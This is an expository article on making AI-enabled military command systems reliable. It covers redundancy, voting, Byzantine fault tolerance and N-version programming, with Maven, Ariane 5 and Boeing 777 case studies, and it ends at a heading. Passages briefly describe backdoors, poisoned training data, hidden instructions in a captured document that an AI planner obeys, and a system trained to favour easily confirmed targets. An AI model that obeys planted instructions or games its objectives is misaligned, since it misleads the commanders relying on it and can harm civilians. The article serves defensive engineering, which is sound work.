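# Redundancy, Separation and Maintenance in AI-Enabled Command Systems

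## What is an AI-enabled command system, and how can it fail or be compromised?

Command and control is the authority and direction that a designated commander exercises over military forces to accomplish a mission. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) adopt this US Department of Defense definition in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*. They distinguish command, which sets the intent and starting conditions, from control, which changes those conditions as the situation develops. For example, a general exercises command by telling a brigade to hold a river crossing, and a staff officer exercises control by later moving an artillery battery because the enemy has appeared on the flank. The definition does not specify who or what performs each function, so it still applies when software takes over part of the work.

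A command system consists of the people, software, networks and procedures that a commander uses to learn what is happening, make decisions and direct forces. Armed forces now use AI models in these systems to combine intelligence, propose targets and draft plans. An AI component is a part of the system whose behaviour comes from a trained model, and it includes the model's tools and memory. Engineers in aviation, nuclear power and other hazardous industries have long relied on redundancy, separation and maintenance to keep complex systems working and to limit the damage when they fail. How well these measures protect a command system with AI components depends on how those components go wrong, which often differs from how a pump or an engine does.

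### AI in command systems in 2026

The best-documented AI-enabled command system is the Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir builds for the US military. It grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon effort that began in 2017 and first aimed to find objects in drone video. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* from CSIS, a Washington think tank, US Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Computer-vision models label possible targets in satellite images and drone video, and human analysts review the labels. For a chosen target, an algorithm ranks the available aircraft and other weapons. The user can compare them by time to strike, distance and fuel, order the strike from the same screen and watch the result. Language models, at first Anthropic's Claude, let users ask about the data in plain English and develop courses of action.

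The United States used Maven heavily in Operation Epic Fury, the air and missile campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. Central Command confirmed within a week that its forces were using AI tools to manage the campaign's data, and said that 1,000 targets were hit in the first 24 hours, according to Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, later said that Maven had helped the military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) quotes a second senior official on Maven's growth from about 50,000 users in January to more than 100,000 in September.

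The Iran war was still going on in late November. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) cites former officials who said the AI-supported systems had largely performed their tasks as programmed. A command system can find and strike targets efficiently but still serve a poor strategy, which engineering safeguards cannot fix.

A newer programme goes further towards linking AI components. The Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) announced "Agent Network" on 25 June 2026, according to MeriTalk. An agent is software that carries out tasks on a user's behalf, often in many steps. Officials say in the department's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* that the agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options within seconds. They add that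 the network "does not autonomously select or strike targets".

It is hard for outsiders to judge how well the system works. In August, Kane and Chaudhry (2026) wrote in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that the department had missed its own July deadline for first demonstrations of its priority AI projects and had not commented on their status. In Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026), a defence intelligence official outside the programme acknowledged that tracking every agent's performance is a major challenge.

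Richard and colleagues distinguish three levels at which AI-enabled command systems can fail. The model is the trained AI system that interprets, reasons and selects actions. The agent is the model plus its memory, the tools it can call and the control loop that runs it. The deployed system is the whole assembly of agents and human operators in their organisation. In Maven's case, Claude is a model; an assistant built on Claude with access to a unit's documents is an agent; and Maven, together with the analysts and rules of the headquarters using it, is a deployed system. Good test results at one level do not carry over to the next. For example, two agents can each produce a sound plan, but the plans can still conflict. An agent that stores memories also changes from week to week, even if its model does not, so its test results become less reliable over time.

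### Random faults, systematic faults and deliberate compromise

A random fault occurs when a part fails through wear, heat or chance. For example, a power supply may burn out, or a stray particle may flip a bit in a memory chip. Identical parts fail at different times, so engineers can measure a failure rate and keep a spare.

A systematic fault is an error in the design, data or instructions that is present in every copy from the start. It causes problems whenever the conditions that trigger it occur. If a programmer forgets about leap years, every machine running that program, including the spare, goes wrong on the same day.

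Most errors in AI components are of the same kind as the leap-year bug. This conclusion comes from how developers make and distribute models, not from a count of incidents. Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The weights do not wear out, and every installation of the model has the same ones, so a gap in the training data affects every copy. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), which a committee wrote for the US Air Force, gives the example of a model trained without data from below-freezing weather, which will be inaccurate in the cold. The committee adds that models cannot reliably detect when an input lies outside what they were trained on, so the component may give no warning.

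Field data show the same clustering of errors. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published in 2024 and therefore older than the current software, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's rate fell below 30 per cent. Its error rate therefore depends on the conditions, and fog over a whole coast makes every copy of the model watching that coast less reliable at the same time.

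AI components run on ordinary hardware, which suffers random faults. Language models also choose their words partly by chance, so the same question can produce a good answer on one run and a bad one on the next. Richard and colleagues point out that this variation accumulates when each step of an agent's work feeds the next. A single bad answer can therefore look like a random fault, but the weights, which all copies of the model share, determine the odds of a bad answer. Asking again may correct an error that arose by chance, but it does little if the model tends to get that kind of question wrong.

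Developers can also introduce systematic faults through the goals they set. *AI Decision Support Systems*, by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, describes a system whose trainers inadvertently reward it for choosing targets that are easy to confirm, so it ranks them above more important ones. According to the paper, researchers have observed failures of this general type in experiments with leading AI models, and such failures are plausible in military use.

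An opponent can deliberately compromise the component by corrupting its training data, feeding false signals to a sensor in the field, or breaking into the computers that run it. The opponent can also plant a backdoor, a hidden response that stays dormant until a chosen trigger appears. The National Academies committee concedes that testers cannot try every possible trigger. It also warns against focusing on exotic attacks, since ordinary weaknesses in software and networks may be the larger risk. Failure rates are of limited help against an intelligent enemy, who picks the worst moment and can attack several parts at once. Such an enemy can also exploit systematic faults, because a blind spot found in one copy of a model exists in every copy.

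### Failure to act and wrongful action

Whatever its origin, a fault in a command system can cause either a failure to act or a wrongful action. For example, the system might not respond to a real attack because it failed to detect it, or it might act on a false alarm or a forged order.

The Iran campaign produced a grave wrongful action on its first day, when a US cruise missile struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them children (Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). The site had once belonged to a military base, and US intelligence maps still did not show that it had become a school. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people working from outdated information. *Провал разведки и технологий* (Калинин, 2026), a Russian-language summary of a later Bloomberg investigation,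 lists Maven, old data and satellite images among the things the Pentagon used. How much the software contributed remains unclear. The outdated data is common to these accounts, and it behaved like a systematic fault, because a second reviewer with the same file would probably have agreed with the first. Semafor noted that reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt that the area was a military target unless they compared old satellite photographs with new ones.

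The case also shows why reducing one of the two failures can increase the other. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), three sources told CNN that officials had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old target data for the sake of "expediency". Heeding the warnings might well have saved the school, but it would also have slowed the campaign, and some real missile launchers might have moved before anyone approved them as targets.

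Requiring two approvals stops more false orders but also more genuine ones. Suppose two officers check each order independently, and each wrongly approves 1 in 100 false orders and wrongly rejects 1 in 100 genuine ones. If an order needs both approvals, a false one gets through only when both officers err, which happens 1 time in 10,000 (0.01 × 0.01). But a genuine order fails if either officer rejects it, which happens about 2 times in 100 (1 − 0.99²), twice as often as with one officer. If either approval is enough, about 2 in 100 false orders get through, but only 1 in 10,000 genuine orders is rejected. The better arrangement depends on the task, since delay is more dangerous for a crew defending a ship against incoming missiles than for a staff choosing buildings to bomb.

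### Redundancy, separation and maintenance

Redundancy means having more than one component able to do a job. A modern car has two hydraulic brake circuits, so if one leaks, the other still provides some braking. Command networks also use redundancy. Before the Iran war, the US Army transferred digital services between theatres for the first time, to back up the network of its Middle East hub (Lawrence, 2026, *Before Iran war, Army NETCOM transferred network and C2 services between theaters*). Redundancy protects less when the components are similar, because the same fault can affect them all. If a mechanic fills both brake circuits with the wrong fluid, both may fail together, and two copies of one AI model may fail together because they share the same flaws.

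Separation means putting barriers between parts so that a fault or intruder in one cannot reach the others. In a house, each electrical circuit has its own breaker, so a faulty kettle cuts power to the kitchen sockets but not to the bedroom lights. In a command system, the barrier may be a firewall, a separate computer or a rule that lets one program read another's output but change nothing. Barriers can also block information that should get through. Investigators of the Minab strike found that an analyst's note about changes at the site had gone unnoticed and that military systems did not communicate with one another, according to a Los Angeles Times account cited in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

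Maintenance covers scheduled testing, repair, updating and retirement. For example, a smoke alarm with a flat battery looks like a working one until there is a fire, but pressing the test button once a month reveals the fault while it is still harmless. Armed forces often postpone such work. Lieutenant General Paul Stanton, the US military's cyber defence commander, warned in *Decades of delayed maintenance has left Pentagon networks in ‘potential peril’* (2026) that decades of delay have left Pentagon networks in "potential peril" for the age of AI. AI also adds a maintenance task, because a component that passed its tests gradually becomes less suited to its surroundings. Its weights stay the same while sensors get dirty, landscapes change and opponents adopt new tactics.

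### An invented example: the coastal command

In an invented example, a small coastal command guards a harbour. Two radars and a drone camera feed an AI fusion component, which merges their reports into one picture and labels each ship or aircraft. An AI planner, an agent built on a language model, uses this picture to draft and rank proposals. A human commander approves, changes or rejects them. Approved orders pass to an order gateway, a computer that checks whether an order is genuine and sends it on to a missile battery and two patrol boats. A node is any person or machine in this chain that receives orders or information and passes them on. Each kind of fault can enter at any stage.

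| Stage | Random fault | Systematic fault | Deliberate compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors | A radar's power supply burns out | Both radars run software that discards slow, low contacts | An opponent transmits false radar echoes |
| Fusion component (AI) | A memory error deletes a contact | The training data held no fishing boats in fog, and the model labels them as missile craft | Poisoned training data makes any hull with a certain painted mark count as civilian |
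| Planner (AI) | The server crashes halfway through a plan | Training rewarded easily confirmed targets, and the planner ranks them too high | An intercepted document contains hidden instructions that the planner follows |
| Commander | The commander falls ill | Routine has taught the staff to approve whatever comes first on the list | An intruder logs in with the commander's stolen password |
| Order gateway | A network card fails | A software error rejects valid orders after a clock change | An intruder steals the key that marks orders as genuine |
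| Units | A patrol boat's radio breaks | All units carry the same outdated map | An opponent jams the link or captures a radio |

Suppose three fishing boats approach the harbour in fog, and the fusion component labels them as missile craft. The planner receives the labels without the raw images and proposes a strike. The commander sees the same labels and the recommendation, and has little time to decide. Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that decision-support systems shape the choice in this way before the human takes part in it. If the commander approves, the gateway verifies that the order is genuine and forwards it, and the battery fires on civilians. Only the fusion component has malfunctioned. A gap in its training could also cause it to label missile craft as fishing boats. That error would pass through the system in the same way, but the planner would propose no strike, so the commander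 would have no proposal to question and the system would fail to act.

All orders pass through the gateway, so an intruder who captured it could forge orders to the battery and both boats, or withhold the real ones, without needing to deceive anyone upstream.

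## How much does redundancy help, and what limits the gain?

In the invented coastal command, a single fusion component labelled three fishing boats as missile craft, and every later stage accepted the label. One remedy is to install three fusion components and act only on a label that at least two of them produce. Engineers call this two-out-of-three voting. The voter is the element that compares the outputs and selects one.

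### Voting arithmetic and shared failures

Suppose each component mislabels a vessel with probability p. The only labels are "hostile" and "civilian", so any two wrong components agree with each other. Suppose also that the components fail independently, meaning that an error in one makes an error in another neither more nor less likely. The group is wrong if exactly two components are wrong or if all three are. There are three possible pairs, and the chance that a given pair is wrong while the remaining component is right is p² × (1 − p). The chance that all three are wrong is p³. The group therefore fails with probability

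3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³

If three independent components each err with probability 0.01, their majority vote errs with probability of about 0.0003, or about 34 times less often than one component. Voting only helps if the components are right more often than not. On a yes-or-no question, three independent components that each err 70 per cent of the time would err 78 per cent of the time as a group.

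Independence is the weak point in this calculation, because fog over the harbour affects all three fusion components at once. Reliability engineers often allow for this with the beta-factor model. It assumes that a share β of each component's failures strikes all the components together and that the rest occur independently. The group then fails with a probability of about

βp + 3[(1 − β)p]² − 2[(1 − β)p]³

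With p = 0.01 and β = 0.1, shared failures contribute 0.001 and independent ones about 0.0002, for a total of about 0.0012. This reduces the 34-fold gain to about 8-fold. Adding components hardly helps, because the shared-failure term βp does not depend on how many there are. The gain can never exceed 1/β, which is 10 here, and better components do not raise that limit. If p falls to 0.001, independent voting would give a 334-fold gain, but with β = 0.1 the gain is still just under 10-fold.

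The model is crude, since a real shared fault may affect two components out of three. It also needs an estimate of β, which has to come from records of components failing together. Experiments with conventional software suggest that β can be large. Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, describes a NASA experiment in which separate teams wrote 20 versions of an inertial guidance program. On average, a voting group of three versions still failed a quarter as often as a single version, which in the beta-factor model means a β of up to a quarter. Between 60 and 80 per cent of the possible groups masked every failure, but a tenth cut the failure rate by 20 per cent or less because they contained similar faults. A buyer choosing three versions could not have known in advance which kind of group they would get.

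### Choosing between failure to act and wrongful action

Redundant components, like the officers who checked each order, can be arranged to require one approval or two. A one-out-of-two arrangement acts if either component calls for action, and a two-out-of-two arrangement acts only if both do. The table also covers two-out-of-three voting and shared failures, assuming that each component misses 1 in 100 real attacks and raises a false alarm in 1 in 100 quiet cases.

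| Arrangement | Failure to act, β = 0 | Failure to act, β = 0.1 | Wrongful action, β = 0 | Wrongful action, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One component | 0.0100 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |
| One-out-of-two | 0.0001 | 0.0011 | 0.0199 | 0.0189 |
| Two-out-of-two | 0.0199 | 0.0189 | 0.0001 | 0.0011 |
| Two-out-of-three | 0.0003 | 0.0012 | 0.0003 | 0.0012 |

Only two-out-of-three makes both failures rarer than they are with one component, which is why designers choose it when they cannot tolerate either.

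Two programs are often enough when a system has a safe state to fall back on. Bishop compares a group of three programs that vote with a fail-safe pair that shuts a plant down whenever the two disagree. If each program has a 90 per cent chance of containing no faults, the group of three has a 97 per cent chance of masking faults, and the pair has a 99 per cent chance of being safe. This works for a nuclear reactor because shutting it down is nearly always safe. The coastal battery has no such safe state, because holding fire is right if the boats are fishing but may be fatal if they carry missiles.

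### Ariane 5 flight 501

The first Ariane 5 rocket was lost on 4 June 1996 because its two inertial reference systems, which measure a rocket's attitude and movement, failed in the same way. One was active, and the other ran beside it on standby with identical hardware and software. If the active unit failed, the main computer would switch to the standby.

The fault lay in software that engineers had carried over almost unchanged from Ariane 4, according to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996). One function aligned the unit before launch and had no use after lift-off, but it ran for about 40 seconds of flight because on Ariane 4 this had allowed a quick restart after a late hold in the countdown. The function converted a number related to horizontal velocity from a 64-bit format into a 16-bit integer, which cannot hold a value above 32,767. The number had stayed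 below this limit on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast, and the number exceeded the limit about 30 seconds after lift-off.

The standby unit detected the error and shut down its processor, as its specification required. The active unit did the same about 0.05 seconds later. The main computer then had no working unit to switch to, and it read the active unit's diagnostic output as flight data. It swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred, and the rocket broke apart.

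Engineers had earlier identified seven variables that could trigger such an error. They protected only four, to keep the processor's workload below 80 per cent and because they believed the other three were physically limited or had a large safety margin. The specification for the units did not include Ariane 5's trajectory, so nobody tested this assumption against it. The full flight simulations used software models instead of the real units. The Board concluded that including the real units could have revealed the fault.

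The Board traced the shutdown rule to a culture of planning only for random hardware failures, for which switching to a spare makes sense. On this flight, the rule shut down two units whose hardware was healthy. For this fault β was 1, so any additional identical unit would have shut down too. The Board recommended that sensors keep sending their best available data after an error. It also said engineers should assume software is faulty until the best accepted methods show it is correct.

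### The Boeing 777 flight computers

The Boeing 777 is a more elaborate example, in which some of the redundant parts differ from one another. Its computers convert the pilot's control movements into electrical commands that move the control surfaces. Yeh (1998) explains in *Design considerations in Boeing 777 fly-by-wire computers* that Boeing used triple redundancy for computing, electrical power, hydraulic power and communication paths.

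*Boeing B-777* (Bartley, 2001) describes an aircraft with three primary flight computers. Each contains three computing "lanes", so nine lanes perform the same calculations. Within a computer, one lane transmits and the other two check it. If a lane produces a wrong output, the other two declare it failed. The three computers also exchange their results, and each sends on the middle value. If they calculated elevator angles of 2.0, 2.1 and 9.0 degrees, for example, all three would send 2.1. Four other units, mainly analogue, turn the commands into signals for the actuators.

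The computers treat their sensors in a similar way, taking the middle reading of three radio altimeters, so a single altimeter that reads 500 feet when the aircraft is at 200 does no harm. If one altimeter has already failed and the other two differ by more than a set amount, the computers discard both readings because they can't tell which is wrong.

The spare lanes also let airlines postpone repairs. According to Bartley, the aircraft may carry passengers for 10 days with two of its nine lanes failed, provided the two are in different computers, and for one day with a whole computer failed. Until the repair is made, it flies with less protection against another fault.

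Sources disagree on how much the lanes differ. Bartley calls them identical. Flight International reports that each computer contains three different sets of microprocessors, with separate power supplies and data interfaces. A forum post by Garlington (1996), written from memory, may reconcile the two. It describes the same source code compiled with three different compilers for three different processors. If that is right, a design error in one chip or compiler would affect one lane in each computer, while an error in the source code would affect all nine lanes.

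Different processors would probably not have saved Ariane 5, because the fault lay in the code and the assumptions behind it. In *A Primer on Architectural Level Fault Tolerance*, Butler (2008) doubts that dissimilar hardware is worth much. He knew of no safety-critical system lost to a hardware design error, but of many lost to errors in application software. Similarly, an armed force that runs one AI model on chips from several manufacturers gains protection against a faulty chip, but any flaw in the model's weights is still present in every installation.

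The 777 has a fallback that avoids the shared software. In its "direct" mode, the four analogue units ignore the flight computers' commands, and cables still link the cockpit to two spoiler panels and an alternate trim control. The main system's sophistication made it harder to deliver on time. According to The Seattle Times' *Computer With Wings* (1995), Boeing received the final version of the key flight-control software 11 months late and had to abandon a conservative development strategy to meet its delivery date.

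### The voter as a single point of failure

Redundant components help little if the voter that compares them is unreliable. A voter that errs once in 1,000 cases raises the error rate of the coastal command's two-out-of-three group from 0.0003 to about 0.0013, even if the components are fully independent. The voter must therefore be much more reliable than the components, which usually means it must be much simpler.

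The logic that manages redundancy can itself contain faults. Butler reports that most of the problems found in flight tests of an experimental F-16 came from this logic. Designers can avoid a central voter by having every computer vote separately, as on the 777, or by letting several actuators push on the same control surface so that the working ones overpower the faulty one. However, a mistake in a voting rule that all the computers share still affects them all.

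A voter also needs outputs that it can compare. Numbers such as elevator angles are easy to compare, but two AI planners may write different plans that are both sound. Bishop describes the same difficulty in railway signalling, where it may be equally safe to stop either of two trains as long as the whole system makes the same choice. Voting separately on each part of a plan can also combine parts of incompatible plans. In the coastal command, one planner might send the first patrol boat north and the second south, while another does the reverse. A voter that settled each boat's course separately could send both north. Asking another language model to judge whether the plans agree would make that model the single point of failure. A simpler solution is to have the planners choose from a short list of actions, such as "track", "warn" and "fire", and to vote on that choice.

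### Byzantine faults

Voting becomes harder when a faulty component sends conflicting data to different peers. Engineers call this a Byzantine fault, after a thought experiment in which Byzantine generals, some of them traitors, must use messengers to agree on an attack. An electrical fault or an intruder can cause it.

In Butler's example, two healthy input channels read a sensor as 176 and 177, while a third, faulty channel reports 207 to one computer and 7 to another. Each computer takes the middle of its three values, so the first gets 177 and the second gets 176. Both computers are healthy and followed the same rule, but they now disagree. If a later vote requires exact matches, a healthy computer can look faulty.

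To withstand f Byzantine participants, a group classically needs at least 3f + 1 members. The reason lies in how many votes a decision requires. Let N be the size of the group and q the number of matching votes needed:

- The f faulty members may stay silent, so the other N − f must be able to decide without them. This requires q ≤ N − f.
- The faulty members may instead vote both ways. Any two sets of q voters share at least 2q − N members. If all the shared members could be faulty, one set could approve "fire" while the other approved "hold". This requires 2q − N > f, so that at least one shared member is honest and has voted only once.

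The largest permitted q is N − f, and substituting it into the second condition gives 2(N − f) − N > f, or N > 3f. With three members and one traitor, two votes must be enough, so the traitor can supply the second vote for each honest member, even if they support different decisions. With four members and one traitor, the threshold rises to three. Any two sets of three then share at least two members, at least one of whom must be honest.

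An ordinary two-out-of-three system can therefore fail because of a single Byzantine fault. The fourth member does not have to be another full computer. Butler describes a Draper Laboratory design with three processors and three simple relay circuits, each of about 50 logic gates, that ensure all the processors use the same inputs. In a command system, similar equipment could ensure that every AI component receives the same data, but it could not ensure that the components' conclusions are correct.

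### Applying Byzantine fault tolerance to AI

deVadoss and Artzt (2025), in *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety*, propose treating an unreliable or malicious AI model as a Byzantine participant. A system that must tolerate one such model would run four in parallel and act only when enough of them agree. They recommend models with different designs, training data, hardware and suppliers, so that one flaw is less likely to affect them all.

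One of their examples shows how much depends on the majority being right. Four of a self-driving car's five decision modules classify an object on the road as a plastic bag, while the fifth classifies it as a person and votes to brake, so the car drives on. If the object were a person and the four modules shared a blind spot, the vote would overrule the only correct module. A rule that braked whenever any module classified an object as a person would avoid this but would cause more needless stops.

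Some experimental evidence supports using panels of AI models. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) tested a panel of AI agents that reviewed proposed changes to cloud computing systems, such as new firewall rules. The reviewers came from different model families and had different roles, and some could veto a change. The study used 500 scenarios and reported results from held-out cases. The share of unsafe changes approved fell from 18.5 per cent with one reviewer to 0.3 per cent with the panel. The median delay was between about 1.5 and 4 seconds.

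This gain of roughly 60-fold comes from the panel's use of vetoes and its weighting of reviewers by past reliability, as well as from counting votes. A veto works like a two-out-of-two rule, so it probably also blocks more of the changes that should go ahead. The safety results also exclude ambiguous scenarios, which a commander has to deal with.

In a companion paper, *The Honest Quorum Problem*, He and Yu (2026) prove that agreement alone cannot guarantee a correct decision when AI models vote. Byzantine fault tolerance assumes that members outside the faulty group judge correctly, but an AI reviewer and its peers can follow every rule of the vote, send everyone the same signed answer and still be wrong. If a hidden cause makes a winning number of copies of a model approve the same bad action, the chance of a bad decision is at least the chance of that cause. Adding copies does not lower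 this floor, which matches the βp term in the beta-factor model.

Their remedy adds two allowances to the classical conditions. One, e, is the largest number of honest members likely to approve the same bad action. The other, u, is the largest number likely to fail to support a good action, for example because they reject it or time out. The required number of votes, q, must then satisfy q > f + e and q ≤ N − f − u, as well as the earlier condition 2q − N > f. If f = 1, e = 3 and u = 1, the smallest workable group has seven members and requires five votes, compared with four members and three votes in the classical case. If all six honest members of that group could make the same mistake, e would be 6 and a decision would need more than seven votes from seven members, so no threshold would work.

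The method depends on accurate estimates of e and u. He and Yu suggest measuring them on test cases with known answers, repeating the measurements about every 30 days, and withdrawing approval whenever a model changes. They also warn that average results may not hold if an adversary chooses the cases, as a military opponent would try to do.

### Why testing cannot prove very low failure rates

In 1993, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli argued that engineers cannot show that a group of software components is extremely reliable by testing each one separately and multiplying the results. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* starts with a common target for critical systems, a failure probability of one in a billion over a 10-hour mission. A system that meets this target would fail on average once in about 10 billion hours. Seeing one failure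 would take more than a million years with one copy on test, and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

Multiplying the failure probabilities of separate versions gives a valid estimate only if the versions fail independently. Suppose that three versions of a program each have a probability p of failing of one in a million per run, a rate that testing can feasibly confirm. If they fail independently, the probability that two or more fail together is about 3p², or 3 in a trillion runs. At one run per second, this is about 1 failure in 100 million hours, which is too rare to confirm by testing the whole system. Butler and Finelli calculate that without the assumption of independence, the chance of failure in any one hour could be anywhere between zero and about 1 in 100.

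A feasible test cannot establish independence either. The probability that two versions fail together is part of the system's failure probability, so it must be at least as low as the target for the whole system. Showing this takes as much testing as before. Butler and Finelli describe versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If the failures were independent, a given pair would fail together once in 10 billion hours. If the true figure were once in 10 million, engineers who ran the system for 100 years would most likely see no joint failure. They would then believe the system was several hundred times more reliable than it was.

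Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* also concludes that testers can justify only relatively modest claims, but a command system can still benefit from those. Slow systems are easier to test because they process fewer inputs per hour of service. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system with one input a day could meet the same one-in-a-billion target after about 1.3 years of testing, if each test took a tenth of a second. They add that slow systems usually need longer for each input, and that testers must also check whether each answer was right. Checking one answer from an AI planner may take an experienced officer an hour.

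A practical approach is to test the coastal command's three fusion components as a group. If the group makes no mistakes in n representative cases, testers can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. About 300 error-free cases would support the figure of 0.01 for a single component, but about 10,000 would be needed to support the group's figure of 0.0003. Recording each component's answers would also show how often the components fail together.

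## Do separately built AI components fail independently?

Testing the coastal command's three fusion components as a group would show how often they fail together, but only after the command had bought them. A buyer would like to know beforehand whether components from different teams or suppliers will make different mistakes. Software engineers have argued about this since the 1980s in work on N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately, all the versions run at once, and a voter takes the majority answer.

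### The missile-interceptor experiment

Knight and Leveson (1986) report the best-known test of the idea in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They gave 27 students at two American universities the same specification for a program that reads simulated radar reflections and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The decision depends on 15 geometric conditions, such as whether a set of radar points fits inside a circle of a given radius.

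The students worked separately and tested their own programs, which then had to pass 200 random cases. Each program had a different set of 200, so that the screening would not remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran the 27 programs on a million more random cases and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests.

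Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the average program failed on about 700 of the million cases. But on some cases as many as eight programs failed at once. If the programs had failed independently at that average rate, the chance of eight failing together on even one of the million cases would have been less than one in a trillion. Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption of independence at the 99 per cent confidence level. They counted an error in any of 241 results as a failure, but only one of those results was the launch decision, so many failures may not have changed the decision.

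Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and three of his former students disputed the result. They called the programming process "casual" and argued that a disciplined one would have removed most of the faults before acceptance. They considered 200 acceptance tests too few. They also pointed to their own study of six versions, in which only one pair of the 82 faults removed before acceptance was identical.

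About five years after the first publication, Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their programs failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments with published failure rates. The 200 test cases were in addition to the students' own testing. Counting identical faults also reveals little about coincident failures, because different faults in unrelated parts of two programs can make both fail on the same input. A NASA-led group that included one of the critics had since tested the independence assumption on 20 other programs, written with a method close to the critics' own, and also rejected it.

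When two of three versions are wrong in different ways, no majority forms, and the critics objected to counting this as a wrong result. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that gives no answer when one is needed has failed. In a command system, matching errors can win a vote and cause a wrongful action, while differing errors leave the voter without a majority and can cause a failure to act.

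Later work by Cai and colleagues supports the critics' objection to the development process. Better training, stable specifications and cleaner procedures greatly reduced coincident failures in that work, which is cited in *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (Almeida, Gashi and colleagues, 2026). A buyer therefore has to measure independence for each group of versions.

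### Why separate teams fail on the same inputs

Knight and Leveson asked their students which parts of the problem were hardest, and the answers were surprisingly similar. Eckhardt and Lee had explained mathematically why this matters. Some inputs are hard for everyone, so teams that never communicate can still fail on the same ones.

For an input x, let θ(x) be the probability that a newly written version gets x wrong. The average of θ over all inputs, E[θ], is the failure rate of a typical version. Two separately written versions both fail on x with probability θ(x)², so over all inputs they fail together with probability

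E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The first term is the value we would get if the components failed independently. The second is the variance in difficulty across inputs, which is zero only if every input is equally hard.

Suppose 1 in 100 vessels approaches the coastal command in thick fog. Each of two fusion components mislabels half of those vessels and none of the others, so each has an error rate of 0.005. If their errors were independent across all vessels, both would mislabel the same vessel in 0.000025 of cases (0.005²). Their errors are independent only within the fog, so both are wrong in a quarter of the foggy cases, or 0.0025 of all cases, which is 100 times as often. Neither component influences the other, but they fail together because the fog is difficult for both.

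Littlewood and Miller extended this model to versions built by different methods, A and B, each with its own pattern of difficulty:

E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance can be negative. If one component fails only in fog and another only when boats crowd together on a clear day, they never fail on the same vessel, which is better than independence. A buyer can therefore look for components that tend to fail in different cases.

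### The experiment repeated with coding agents

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, June 2026) repeated the missile-interceptor experiment with AI coding agents in place of the students. It used 23 models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and members of the Qwen and Gemma families. Each model had to write the program in Python, Rust and Pascal, giving 69 configurations. The agents received the original specification and 15 worked examples, with no hints about algorithms.

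Of the 69 configurations, 48 yielded a program that passed the 200-case screening. Twelve others did not deliver the required program, five delivered one that crashed, and four delivered one that gave a wrong answer. On a million random cases, 27 of the 48 programs never failed. Two or more programs failed together on 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. Programs from different agents often failed on exactly the same cases, as happened in 87 of the 158 cross-agent pairs in which both programs failed at least once.

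Most of the shared failures came from one geometric mistake. Two of the conditions depend on whether three radar points fit inside a circle of a given radius. The correct check uses the smallest circle that contains all three points. Many agents instead calculated the circumcircle, which passes through all three and can be much larger. For points at (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the smallest enclosing circle has a radius of 5, but the circumcircle has a radius of 13. A program with this mistake would wrongly report that the points do not fit inside a circle of radius 6. Geometric calculations had also been the main source of shared faults among the students' programs. A few other failures arose because the specification was ambiguous about how to measure an angle.

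Voting still reduced failures. Ron and colleagues evaluated all 17,296 possible groups of three programs and found a mean of 131 failures per million, compared with 387 for single programs. Sixty-eight per cent of the groups never failed, against 56 per cent of the single programs.

Both findings follow from how the failures were distributed. The published counts fit a pattern in which 18 of the 48 programs fail on the same 419 cases. A random group of three contains at least two of those 18 about 31 per cent of the time. Their shared mistake is then the majority answer, so the group fails on all 419 cases. Nearly all the other groups outvote the mistake and never fail. The average across all groups is therefore 0.31 × 419, or about 131 failures per group.

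A single bad program also inflates the improvement. It failed 10,469 times, more than half of all recorded failures. The other 47 programs averaged about 173 failures per million, much closer to the groups' 131. Voting protected well against one unusually poor program but less well against a misunderstanding shared by several programmers.

The experiment used one specification and one program per configuration, so a second run could produce different counts. A broader study, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Pato Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026), found similar results. It tested 12 models, including GPT-4.1-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, on 224 programming problems in five languages. Voting among three programs raised the share of problems solved from 0.88 to 0.90, which was 43 per cent of the gain that independent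 failures would have allowed. With three programs from the same model, the figure was 27 per cent. The choice of model mattered more than the programming language, and rewording the instructions made almost no difference. Failures overlapped most on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum permitted size.

### Are correlated versions worth buying?

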